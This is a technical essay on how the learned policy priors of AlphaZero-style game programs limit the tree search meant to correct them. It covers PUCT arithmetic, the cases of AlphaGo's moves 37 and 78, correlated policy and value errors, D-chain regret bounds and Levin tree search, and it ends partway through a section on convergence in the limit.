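# How learned policy priors bias and limit the search meant to correct them

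## Policy networks, value networks and tree search

A learned policy prior is the probability that a trained neural network assigns to each available action before any search begins. Researchers have studied such priors most closely in programs that play board games, such as AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go, and KataGo, an open-source Go program with a similar design. These programs choose a move by searching through possible continuations. The search is meant to improve on the network's first guess, but at almost every step it relies on the network's output to choose which continuations to explore and to score them.

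### A few rules of Go

Much of the evidence about these programs comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board, so even a very large group can be lost in one move if it has only one liberty left.

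A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its own stones plus the empty points it surrounds. Before counting, human players usually agree on which stones are beyond saving and remove them. Programs tend to train under the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is one of these programs. Under these rules, a stray enemy stone inside a player's territory can stop that player from counting the empty points around it, so a player who passes too early can lose a game that looked won.

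### Why a program cannot search everything

A game tree shows every possible continuation from the current position. That position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position with branches of its own. In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every branch to the end of the game, checking who wins, and working backwards on the assumption that both players always choose their best move. This procedure is called minimax.

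Exhaustive search is infeasible in chess and Go because there are too many possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per turn over roughly 80 turns for chess, and about 250 over roughly 150 for Go. Raising the number of moves per turn to the power of the number of turns gives approximately 10^123 possible games for chess and 10^360 for Go. Looking just four turns ahead in Go means considering nearly four billion sequences.

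Chess programs searched a limited distance ahead and scored the resulting positions with a handcrafted formula. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second. Plaat (2020) recounts in *Learning to Play* that Go programs using the same method stayed at a middling amateur level. They began to improve again with Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, which samples lines of play instead of trying to cover them all. Plaat describes this as "deliberately missing moves". It worked because a Go program can skip most moves as long as its sample gives a reliable picture on average, though the program then needs some way to determine which moves to skip.

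### The policy network and the value network

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues described in 2016, used trained networks to limit its tree search. Its policy network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move, which reduces the breadth of the tree by letting the search concentrate on a few candidates. Its value network takes a position and outputs one number, an estimate of who will win, so the search can stop long before the end of the game, reducing the tree's depth.

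DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It picked the human's move in 57 percent of positions held back from training. A second version improved by playing against earlier copies of itself. Without any search, that version won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

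AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only on human moves than with the one trained further through self-play, even though the self-trained network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-trained network had optimised for the single best one. If that is right, a network can be good at choosing a move and still be poor at proposing alternatives, which a search needs most when the favoured move is a mistake.

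DeepMind trained the value network to predict the results of games that the policy network played against itself. These results were a substitute for the outcome under perfect play, which nobody knows for most Go positions. The value network therefore learned how positions turn out when the same policy plays both sides. It can give a high value to a position with a hidden flaw if neither side ever exploits the flaw.

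AlphaGo's successors merge the two networks into one with two outputs. The names "policy network" and "value network" are still convenient for those outputs. For a position s, the merged network produces a vector of move probabilities p, which serves as the prior, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

### One pass of the search

The search builds its tree one position at a time, by repeating a short cycle of four steps: select, expand, evaluate and back up.

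Selection starts at the root. At each position already in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search tries the move more often. The exact formula is called PUCT. The program repeats this step until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

The program then adds the new position to the tree, with one branch for each legal move. It runs the network once on the position and stores each move's prior on its branch, where it will influence later selections.

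The same run of the network also gives the leaf evaluation, which is the value v of the position where this line of search stopped. The original AlphaGo mixed this value with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the simulated games and used the network alone. If the line reaches the end of the game, the program uses the true result instead.

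Finally, the program backs up the new value along the path to the root, adding one to each move's visit count and updating each move's average. The value changes sign at every turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other, as Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020) describe in their summary of the method in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*. Suppose a move has had four visits with an average value of 0.5, and a fifth visit goes deeper and returns −0.5 from the same player's side. The average falls only to 0.3, so the search needs to return to the bad line several times before the average fully reflects it.

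### Visits, and why the most visited move is played

A visit is one pass of the search through a move or position, and visits per move are the usual measure of how much a program searches before it plays. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits per move during training, and AlphaZero used 800. Spread evenly over 250 legal moves, 1,600 visits would allow about six each. The search instead concentrates them on a handful of candidates, and the design's strength comes from this selectivity. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that in chess AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games. A program that examines so few positions depends heavily on picking the right ones.

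When the budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because an average over a few visits is unreliable. A move with two visits and an average of 0.9 may score that high because of one mistaken leaf evaluation, while a single mistake has little effect on an average of 0.6 over 900 visits. Silver and colleagues say AlphaGo used this rule because the visit count is less sensitive to outliers. AlphaGo also searched for longer when the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed.

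Because visits accumulate over the whole search, a move that the prior favoured early on can keep its lead in visits for a while after its average value has dropped below another move's. Czech and colleagues changed their chess program to take average values into account in the final choice, so that it would switch more quickly to a better second candidate.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero start with random weights and no human games. The program plays against itself, which researchers call self-play, and runs a search at every turn. It converts the visit counts at the root into a probability distribution π, so that a move with 800 of 1,600 visits receives 0.5. This distribution is the policy target. When the game ends, the program labels each position with the result z, +1 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce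 the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The middle term pulls the prior towards the search's distribution of visits, and the last discourages large weights. The updated network guides the next round of searches, those searches supply new targets, and so on. After three days and 4.9 million games of this, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. KataGo learns by a similar procedure.

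*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) developed the same idea for the board game Hex and called it Expert Iteration. The slow search is the expert, and the fast network is an apprentice that imitates it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) calls the result a "cycle of mutual improvement". The cycle works only if the search improves on the network it started from, and two papers qualify the claim that it does. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero's search "usually" selects much stronger moves than the raw network, and *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (2019) has the expert adjust, and "ideally improve", the apprentice's distribution.

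### The case for expecting search to correct the network

There is good evidence that search can improve on a learned policy. DeepMind rated the finished AlphaGo Zero network with and without search on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. With five seconds of search per move, it scored 5,185. The weights were identical, so the whole difference came from looking ahead. Anthony and colleagues compare this to the way "human players can correct inaccurate intuitions through lookahead".

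Individual games seem to support the comparison. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised the commentators, some of whom thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten the year before, later examined the program's data. In his account, which Plaat reproduces, the data indicated that a human player would hardly consider the move, and AlphaGo had predicted a different one a few turns earlier. Because the prior was learned from human games, it presumably gave the move a low probability, but the search chose it anyway.

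Theory offers some support too. Silver and colleagues note that Monte Carlo tree search converges to optimal play as the number of simulations grows without limit. For realistic budgets, the AlphaZero paper argues that Monte Carlo tree search averages over many evaluations, so their errors "tend to cancel out", whereas minimax carries the largest evaluation error in a subtree up to its root. This is plausible when some estimates are too high and others too low. But if the network overrates every position of a certain kind, and the search keeps reaching such positions, the average will be about as wrong as the individual estimates.

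The rules of the game are the search's only source of information independent of the network. They determine exactly which position each move leads to and who has won once the game is over. But in the middle of a Go game, most lines of search stop well before the end, and for those lines the network that the search is meant to correct supplies both the priors and the leaf evaluations.

### Compiled judgements and their reasons

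Training a network to copy a search compiles the search's judgements, meaning that the network now produces directly what search or reasoning first established. People also compile judgements. Suppose a driver's usual road to work is being dug up, and she compares routes and finds that turning left at the petrol station avoids the delay. Some months later her judgement is compiled, and she turns left without thinking. The judgement was correct because of a means-ends link, which exists when an action is worth taking because it leads to some further result. Here, the turn took her around the roadworks. When the roadworks end, the link is gone, but the turn still feels right to her. She might even plan her journey afresh and compare only routes that begin with the left turn.

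The policy target in the training loop similarly omits the reasons for a move. The search tree contains those reasons while the search is running, for example that a stone leads to an exchange that captures a group ten turns later, but the target records only each move's share of the visits. Anthony and colleagues mention, as a practical convenience, that a vector of well under one kilobyte can summarise a finished plan. The network may still represent some of the consequences internally, since that could help it predict what a search would favour, but the target does not require it to.

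Relying on the policy network's learned judgement usually does no harm, because that judgement is good and takes far less computation than the search that produced it. But if the judgement was wrong from the start, or the reason for it no longer holds, it will still guide any new search. How much that search can correct depends partly on how the program divides its visits among moves, because a neglected good move can displace a favoured bad one only if the search visits it enough times.

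## How the search rule divides effort according to the prior

AlphaZero-style programs divide their visits with the PUCT formula. Whenever a pass of the search arrives at a position in the tree, the program gives every legal move a the score

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

and follows the move with the highest one. Q(a) is the move's average value so far, from the viewpoint of the player to move. P(a) is its prior. N counts the visits to all the moves from this position together, n(a) counts the visits to this move alone, and c is a constant that sets how heavily the bonus weighs against the average.

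Every move's bonus contains the same √N, so all the bonuses creep upwards as the search goes on. A visit to a move raises its own 1 + n(a) and pushes its bonus down again. Suppose c is 1.5 and a position has had 100 visits, split between two of its moves (the table leaves out the other legal moves):

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | 0.60 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.399 |
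| B | 0.10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.136 | 0.386 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 (assumed) | 0.150 | 0.250 |

Move A gets the next visit. If the averages don't change, A gets eleven visits in a row before B's score passes A's and B gets one. C has the largest bonus of the three, but it has to make up a deficit of 0.2 in value, and its bonus grows slowly because its prior is so small.

### A bandit problem with a predictor

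*Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* (Rosin, 2009; journal version 2011) introduced the idea of steering a search rule with a prior. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces K slot machines ("arms"), each of which pays between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution that the gambler doesn't know. The gambler tries to minimize regret, which is the payoff lost over n pulls compared with pulling the best arm every time. A standard rule, UCB1, pulls the arm with the highest sum of average payoff and exploration bonus, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(K n log n).

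The K in that expression is a problem for Go, where the arms are the hundreds of legal moves. Rosin therefore added a predictor, which is applied to the situation once, before the first pull, and assigns each arm a positive weight, with the weights summing to one. His rule, PUCB, subtracts a penalty from each arm's score in inverse proportion to the arm's weight. Its regret is at most 17 √(n log n) / M\*, where M\* is the weight on the best arm, so the bound depends on the quality of the predictor instead of K.

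If the predictor puts half its weight on the best arm, this bound is very good when K is large. If it puts 0.001 there, the bound is 17,000 √(n log n), which exceeds the gambler's maximum possible loss until n reaches about 6.5 billion. Rosin notes that the constant is loose, so PUCB may do much better in practice, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee when the predictor is confidently wrong.

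PUCT is a loose variant of Rosin's rule, PUCB. It adds a bonus proportional to the prior where PUCB subtracts a penalty, and it replaces the logarithm with a plain square root. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, describe AlphaZero's version as handcrafted and only loosely inspired by bandits, so it doesn't inherit Rosin's guarantee. Moves in a game tree also differ from slot machines with fixed odds, because a move's average value shifts as the search below it improves.

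### The assumed value of an untried move

A move with no visits has no average value, so the program has to assume one. Programmers call this assumption first-play urgency, and it matters more than one might expect.

Rosin's rule assumes that an unpulled arm pays 1, the maximum. Czech and colleagues' chess program treats unvisited moves as certain losses, worth −1. In AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues started each new branch with a visit count and a total value of zero. A program that treats this empty record as an average of zero values every untried move as an even game. When a player is well ahead, untried moves then look worse than familiar ones and the search stays narrow, but when the player is behind, they look better and the search tries many of them almost at once. Setting the value of untried moves a little below the average of those already tried keeps the search about equally selective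 in good and bad positions.

### How much search a neglected move needs

From the formula one can work out when an untried move gets its first visit. Let g be the gap between the favourite's average value and the value the program assumes for the untried move. The untried move has n(a) = 0, so its bonus is simply c P √N. To win a visit, this bonus must at least cover the gap:

c P √N > g, which means N > (g / (c P))²

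The amount of search needed before the program first looks at a move is inversely proportional to the square of the move's prior, so a move with a tenth of another's prior needs a hundred times as much search.

With c = 1.5 and a gap of 0.2, as for move C above, the threshold is about 180 visits. It rises to 18,000 for a prior of 0.001 and 1.8 million for 0.0001. These figures are too low because the favourite also has a bonus, and in the example C is first visited only after nearly 300 visits. The correction is proportionally smaller in longer searches, so with a prior of 0.001 the first visit would come at about 19,000.

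Other settings change the numbers a lot:

| Prior of the untried move | c = 1.5, gap 0.2 | c = 5, gap 0.2 | c rising from 2.5, gap 1.2 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.01 | 180 | 16 | 2,100 |
| 0.001 | 18,000 | 1,600 | 83,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.8 million | 160,000 | 2.6 million |

The middle column uses the constant from the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The last column uses the settings of Czech and colleagues, with a favourite worth 0.2 and untried moves counted as losses. Their c grows slowly with the number of visits, so a move with a tenfold smaller prior needs 30 to 40 times as much search, instead of 100 times. Even so, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit only after millions of others.

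Rosin's original rule behaves in much the same way. He proves that an arm gets no pulls in n trials if its weight is below M/(1.61 √n), where M can be the weight of any other arm. If another arm has a weight of 0.5, an arm with a weight of 0.001 therefore gets no pulls for at least 96,000 trials, and one with a weight of 0.0001 gets none for a hundred times as many. This holds even though Rosin assumes the best possible payoff for untried arms. It also holds when the neglected arm is the best one, because an arm's payoff is unknown until it is pulled.

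### What happens after the first visit

Each visit to a move produces one leaf evaluation. If that evaluation is high, the move's average value jumps, and the prior soon hardly matters because the search can select the move on value. If it is mediocre, the search returns to other moves and takes longer to revisit this one each time, because every visit adds to the denominator of the move's bonus.

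If the move's average stays 0.2 below the favourite's, its k-th visit comes when N is about k² times the threshold for the first, because its bonus after n visits is c P √N / (1 + n). With a prior of 0.01 and c = 1.5, the first visit comes at about N = 180, the second at 710, the third at 1,600 and the tenth at 18,000. The move's visits grow only as √N, so a hundred times more search gives it ten times more visits and cuts its share of the total by a factor of ten.

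This is desirable if the move really is worse, but some good moves look bad at first. A sacrifice in chess loses a piece immediately and wins the game several turns later, so a couple of leaf evaluations taken just after it may well be too low. The search then needs to go deeper, and it applies the same formula at every position it reaches. Suppose the sacrifice works only because of a follow-up that also has a prior of 0.01 and the same gap. The program won't try the follow-up until it has visited the position where that move is available about 180 times. By the k² rule, the sacrifice doesn't get 180 visits until the whole search has made about 5.6 million.

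Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, study an extreme case of this compounding. In their example, a chain of D decisions offers two options at each step. One ends the chain and pays a reward that gets slightly smaller with every step, and the other pays nothing but continues the chain. The largest reward comes only at the very end. They prove that the number of visits AlphaZero's rule needs to reach it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the chain. For 20 decisions and c = 4, their formula gives at least 2^256 visits, or roughly 10^77, whereas trying every path in turn would take about a million.

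Their proof gives both options a prior of one half, so the difficulty comes from a bonus that falls as 1/(1 + n) and from averages that reflect the disappointing early steps, not from a bad prior. It is also a worst case, in which the program has to keep revisiting endings it has already seen and ties are broken against the good path. I expect real positions to be much less difficult. But a low prior on the right option would make this kind of problem worse, because it lowers that option's bonus at each step.

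### A trade-off between value and closeness to the prior

Grill and colleagues found a way to describe what the whole pattern of visits is aiming at. Write A for the number of legal moves, and let y be any way of dividing the search's effort among them, as shares that sum to one. They show that the visit shares produced by PUCT approximately maximise

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c √N / (A + N)

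The sum is the average value of the moves, weighted by their shares. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares are from the network's prior. So the search behaves like a compromise between picking the best-scoring moves and staying close to the prior, and λ is the weight on staying close.

λ rises until N reaches the number of legal moves, then falls, roughly as 1/√N for large N. With 250 legal moves and c = 1.5, it is about 0.04 at 800 visits, 0.015 at 10,000 and 0.0015 at a million. Grill and colleagues call λ a decreasing function of N, which is true only once N exceeds the number of moves.

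The exact solution is y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is a number slightly above the best average value, chosen so that the shares sum to one. If two moves have the same average value, their shares stay in the ratio of their priors however long the search runs. As λ fades, it helps a neglected move only if the search has found that move to be better.

A very low prior does most of its harm by delaying the discovery that a move is good. Once the search has found that the move is better, it overrides the prior fairly easily. Suppose the favourite has a prior of 0.6, a neglected move has a prior of 0.001 but is better by 0.05, and both values are already known. With 250 legal moves and a budget of 1,000 visits, the exact solution gives the neglected move at least as large a share as the favourite. But the search has to try a move to find out its value, and under the earlier assumptions it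 first tries this one after about 18,000 visits.

The approximation is also least accurate for such moves. The exact solution gives every move with a positive prior some share of the visits, but a search can only make whole visits. At 800 visits, the exact share for a move with a prior of 0.001 that looks 0.2 worse than the favourite is about a seventh of a visit, so in practice the move gets none.

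Grill and colleagues modified MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment, to use the exact solution in place of visit counts. They changed how it searched, how it chose its final action and what its policy network learned to copy. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program scored much higher than the original with 5 simulations per step, about the same from roughly 24, and only marginally higher at 50. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from giving the policy network a better target to copy. Visit counts are evidently a poor summary of a search when there are fewer visits than actions, as is often the case for Go programs with a few hundred visits per move.

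### What the search gains from the bias

If a program trusted the prior less, it would spread its visits over more moves and its search would reach fewer turns ahead. A search that tried all 250 moves at every turn would use up 1,600 visits before it had finished looking two turns ahead, and a million visits would get it about two and a half turns. A search that keeps to three candidates per turn gets nearly seven turns ahead with 1,600 visits and more than twelve with a million. Looking only two turns ahead is close to useless in Go, where a fight can run for dozens of moves.

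Silver and colleagues measured how much the policy network contributed to AlphaGo's strength by running versions of the program with different parts removed or replaced, at five seconds per move on a single machine. The full program had an Elo rating of 2,890. Replacing the policy network's priors with those of a much simpler model based on small patterns of stones lowered the rating to 2,077. Removing the value network (2,416) or the fast simulated games (2,177) lowered it less. The comparison probably understates the value of having a prior at all, since the version with the simpler model still had one.

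Ignoring moves with very low priors can also be justified statistically. If a network's probabilities are well calibrated, a move with a prior of 0.0001 is the right one about once in ten thousand times, so a program that never searches such moves will rarely miss the right move. This argument works for typical positions, but it is much weaker when an opponent deliberately steers towards positions where the network is wrong.

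How much the bias harms play also depends on the game. Plaat recalls that his generation of researchers learned to make programs try every move, because a harmless-looking move can begin a deep attack. *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level* (Czech, Willig and colleagues, 2019) similarly notes that in chess-like games a player often has to find one narrow sequence of forcing moves. Researchers had long considered Monte Carlo tree search weaker than minimax in such games because it tends to fall into shallow traps. AlphaZero's chess results show that a good enough network can more than make up for this weakness overall, but they don't show that the search no longer falls into traps.

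### AlphaGo's moves 37 and 78

In AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its search overcame a tiny prior on one move and apparently failed to do so on another. Shortly after the match, Google reported that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". It gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats both figures.

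The numbers almost certainly came from the policy network, which DeepMind had trained to predict human moves, though neither statement names the network. The figure may not be exactly the P in the formula, because AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them as priors.

If P was about 0.0001 for move 37, and the program still used c = 5, then with a gap of 0.2 the move would have received its first visit after around 160,000 visits in total. That may have been within reach, since the distributed version of AlphaGo had already run on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. But that version looked at the replies to a move only after the move had received more than 40 visits, which would have taken over 250 million visits in total if the gap had stayed at 0.2. So the first few evaluations seem to have been good enough to close the gap, after which the move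 could gather visits because of its scores and overtake the favourite.

AlphaGo needed to anticipate move 78 as a possible reply by Lee. The search uses the same policy network to predict the opponent's moves as to propose its own, and a reply with a prior of 0.0001 is searched very little. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion among Go players, Uberdude guessed at the time that few lines of the search had included the move, because he had heard that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, put AlphaGo's estimate for it at less than 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo keeps the relevant part of its tree from one turn to the next, so it would also have had little analysis to reuse once Lee played the move. This account is plausible, but DeepMind hasn't published the visit counts, and nobody can calculate the threshold without the program's settings for that match.

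A low prior on move 78 can't be the whole explanation. In Twitter posts reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's mistake was its own reply at move 79. By then Lee's stone was on the board, and every line of the search included it. According to an encyclopedia article hosted by O'Reilly, Aja Huang of the DeepMind team later partly blamed the policy network's guidance after move 78, so low priors on later moves may have hidden the right continuation. But Hassabis also reported that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70 percent chance of winning at move 79, and that this estimate collapsed only around move 87.

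## Why extra search can leave a wrong judgement in place

A low prior does the most harm when the value network is also wrong. Suppose a program's favourite move loses by force and a move with a low prior would save the game. More search can correct the choice if leaf evaluations below the favourite get worse as the lines go deeper, which frees visits for other moves, or if the first visits to the low-prior move return high values and attract more. Both depend on the value network. If it rates every position below the favourite as winning and gives the saving move a mediocre value, only the slowly growing exploration bonus directs the search to other moves, and most extra visits add to the favourite's lead.

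### Why the two errors tend to coincide

The policy and value estimates usually come from one network, so their errors can fall on the same position more often than independent errors would. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes the standard design, in which both outputs come from small "heads" on top of a shared stack of layers. If the shared layers fail to represent some feature of a position, neither head can take it into account.

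The policy and value heads also learn from the same self-play games, so a refutation that the policy overlooks is rare in the value head's training data.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured this link between policy and value errors in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's design. They collected 8,648 puzzles with a clearly best move that the policy head fails to rank first. The value head's estimate of the player's chance of winning at the start of these puzzles averaged 21.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for a set of puzzles that the policy solves. The value head therefore mostly missed the wins that the policy missed.

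They then averaged the value head's estimates for the positions after each legal move, weighting each estimate by the move's probability under the policy. The result was 23.0 percent, close to the direct estimate, so the value head rates a position roughly as if the policy were picking the next move. The policy gave the solution an average probability of 16.9 percent, and the solution supplied 12.8 of the 23 points. By the same arithmetic, a winning move with a probability of 1 percent would supply less than one point and barely affect the estimate.

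The value head's estimate rose to 75.6 percent once the solution had been played, which is why search could solve most of the puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to generate training data, typically with about 860 visits, the solution received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. In most of the 49 failures, the value head rated the position after the solution as losing. A low prior can't have kept the search from trying the solution in those cases, because this version of the search treats untried root moves as certain wins and so visits each at least once. The search visited another move more because the solution was evaluated so poorly.

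The 99.4 percent figure would probably be lower across a wider range of positions. The researchers kept only puzzles where, after the first move, the network gives more than half its probability to each of the player's remaining correct moves. Search therefore only has to overcome the network's error on the first move. It would have a harder time in positions where the network misjudges several moves in a row.

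Value errors can have only a modest effect on average. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) studied programs that pick teams of characters for online battle games, using simulated worlds where each team's true value is known. Replacing the search's learned values with the true ones, with everything else fixed, improved its choices by 1.6 points on average. The gain ranged from near zero in some worlds to 6 points in others. The search also didn't systematically overestimate the teams it chose. But an average over ordinary cases is weak evidence about the worst positions, which are the ones an opponent would look for.

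### How averaging delays a correction

A move's value is an average over its visits, so a refutation lowers it only gradually, and more slowly the more visits the move has already had. If the favourite has averaged 0.98 over 50 visits and the next visit leads to a forced loss, worth −1, the average falls only to about 0.94.

The search will now tend to follow the refuting reply whenever it visits the favourite, because that reply is the opponent's best. If each of these visits returns −1, the number it takes to bring an average of v over n visits down to a lower value t is

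n (v − t) / (1 + t)

Lowering the favourite's average from 0.98 to 0.5 takes 16 more visits if it has already had 50, 256 if it has had 800, and 3,200 if it has had 10,000. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) derive the corresponding formula for the opposite case, a good move whose average has to recover from a poor start. In both cases, the number of extra visits needed is proportional to the number already made.

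Playing the most visited move adds to the delay. If the budget is 1,000 visits and the favourite already has 800 when the search finds its refutation, no other move can catch up, so a program that chooses by visit count alone will play the refuted move.

Ramanujan and colleagues tested the effect on artificial game trees 20 levels deep. They used UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search before AlphaGo, which applies the UCB1 bandit rule at every position and has no learned prior. One of the two root moves won by force. The other lost against correct play, but the outcomes below it were better on average than those below the winning move. When both the win and the refutation of the bad move were close to the root, UCT settled on the win after 36 visits if its first samples favoured the right move, and after 148 if they didn't. With the refutation deep in the tree, it took 560 and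 3,800 visits respectively.

Replacing the average with the minimax value would make the program react at once, but it would react just as quickly to a single bad leaf evaluation. Ramanujan and colleagues write that simple minimaxing tends to be "very brittle", and they leave finding a better way to back up values to later work.

### The D-chain

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, devised the D-chain, the chain of decisions described earlier, to examine how long misleading averages can delay a search. Orseau and Munos later fixed an oversight in the proof and extended it to AlphaZero's rule.

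At each of the chain's D decisions, the program can stop or go on. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, and the reward for stopping falls by 1/D at each later decision, reaching 0 at the last. Going on every time gives a reward of 1. With 20 decisions, the rewards for stopping are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on, so until the search reaches the end of the chain, stopping now always looks better than going on.

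Let m(d) be the number of visits to the position reached by going on d times, so that m(0) is the total. Let b be the product of the PUCT constant c and the prior on going on. Now take the first pass that gets all the way to the end. At each decision along the way, going on must have scored at least as high as stopping. Stopping at decision number d pays 1 − d/D. Everything the search has found further along pays at most 1 − (d + 1)/D, since it hasn't seen the final reward yet. Going on is therefore behind by at least 1/D in average value, and its bonus has to make up the difference:

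b √m(d−1) / (m(d) + 1) ≥ 1/D

Rearranging gives the recursion

m(d−1) ≥ (m(d) / (bD))²

So each step back towards the root divides the required number of visits by bD and then squares the result. The requirement grows only if m(d) is already larger than (bD)², and a second inequality shows that m(d) becomes that large. With equal priors, the search picks going on in a pass only if going on has had no more visits than stopping. Each position on the chain must therefore have at least twice as many visits as the next, which gives m(d) ≥ 2^(D−d).

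For D = 20, c = 4 and priors of one half, b is 2 and bD is 40. The doubling rule requires at least 4,096 visits to the position eight steps along the chain. The recursion does the rest:

| Steps along the chain | Visits required, at least |
|--|--|
| 8 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 69,000 |
| 5 | 3 million |
| 4 | 5 billion |
| 3 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^55 |
| 0 (the root) | 5 × 10^107 |

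Orseau and Munos give a simpler and looser bound for the total, 2^(2^k), where k is D − 1 − 2 log₂(bD) rounded down. Here k is 8, which gives the 2^256 visits quoted earlier. Their paper prints 2^2048 for this example, which doesn't follow from the formula.

Every reward in this example is accurate, so the search can go wrong even without an inaccurate value network. Lowering the prior on continuing from 0.5 to 0.05 would make the problem much worse, because b would fall to 0.2 and the same formula would give 2^32768.

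The proof assumes that the program keeps returning to endings it has already seen. Orseau and Munos point out that the bound doesn't apply to a program that never does this. In the original version of the chain, each decision to stop leads to a subtree of positions with the same payoff, so crossing off finished lines helps less because there is always another that looks just as good. Similarly, many different sequences of moves in Go can lead to the same result.

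### Levin tree search

A search can use a policy without risking delays this long, at least in some problems. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search, which looks for a path to a goal without using value estimates. It always expands the position with the lowest d/π, where d is the number of positions on the path to it, including the start, and π is the path's probability under the policy, found by multiplying the probabilities of its moves.

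The search has to rank paths by length as well as probability. If it used probability alone, it could follow an endless path whose probability stays at one half and never try one whose probability is one quarter.

Orseau and colleagues prove that the search reaches a goal after at most d/π expansions, where d and π belong to the goal with the lowest d/π. If C is that lowest value, every position expanded before the goal has a d/π of at most C, so the length of each branch in the tree is at most C times its probability. The probabilities of the branches add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most C, and the tree can't contain more than C positions.

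On a chain of 20 decisions with even priors, the bound is 21 × 2^20, or about 22 million expansions. The bound is less sensitive to a low prior than PUCT is. Dividing one move's prior by ten multiplies the bound by ten, but it multiplies the wait for a first visit under PUCT by a hundred. Low priors still compound along a path, so two moves with priors of 0.0001 multiply the bound by 100 million. No method can avoid this entirely. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) recounts that for any policy there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of d/π expansions in the worst case.

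Levin tree search gets its guarantee by leaving out information that is usually helpful. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis (2021) restore some of it by adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, and they keep a bound that depends on the quality of both the policy and the estimate. They note that PUCT "lacks guarantees on its search effort" in such problems. Their method compared favourably with PUCT on three kinds of puzzle, in both problems solved and search time.

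None of this carries over directly to Go or chess. The guarantee covers problems with a single agent, moves with predictable results and a recognisable goal, and *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) still works within those limits. In a two-player game, a path to a won position isn't a solution, because the opponent chooses half the moves on it.

### What correctness in the limit is worth

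Defenders of tree search can reply that it eventually corrects any error. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, note that Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best move in the limit. A neglected move's exploration bonus keeps growing, so the search keeps returning to every move and, in a finite game, eventually reaches the real endings. The true outcomes then come to outweigh any bad leaf evaluations. PUCT has the same property as long as every prior is above zero.

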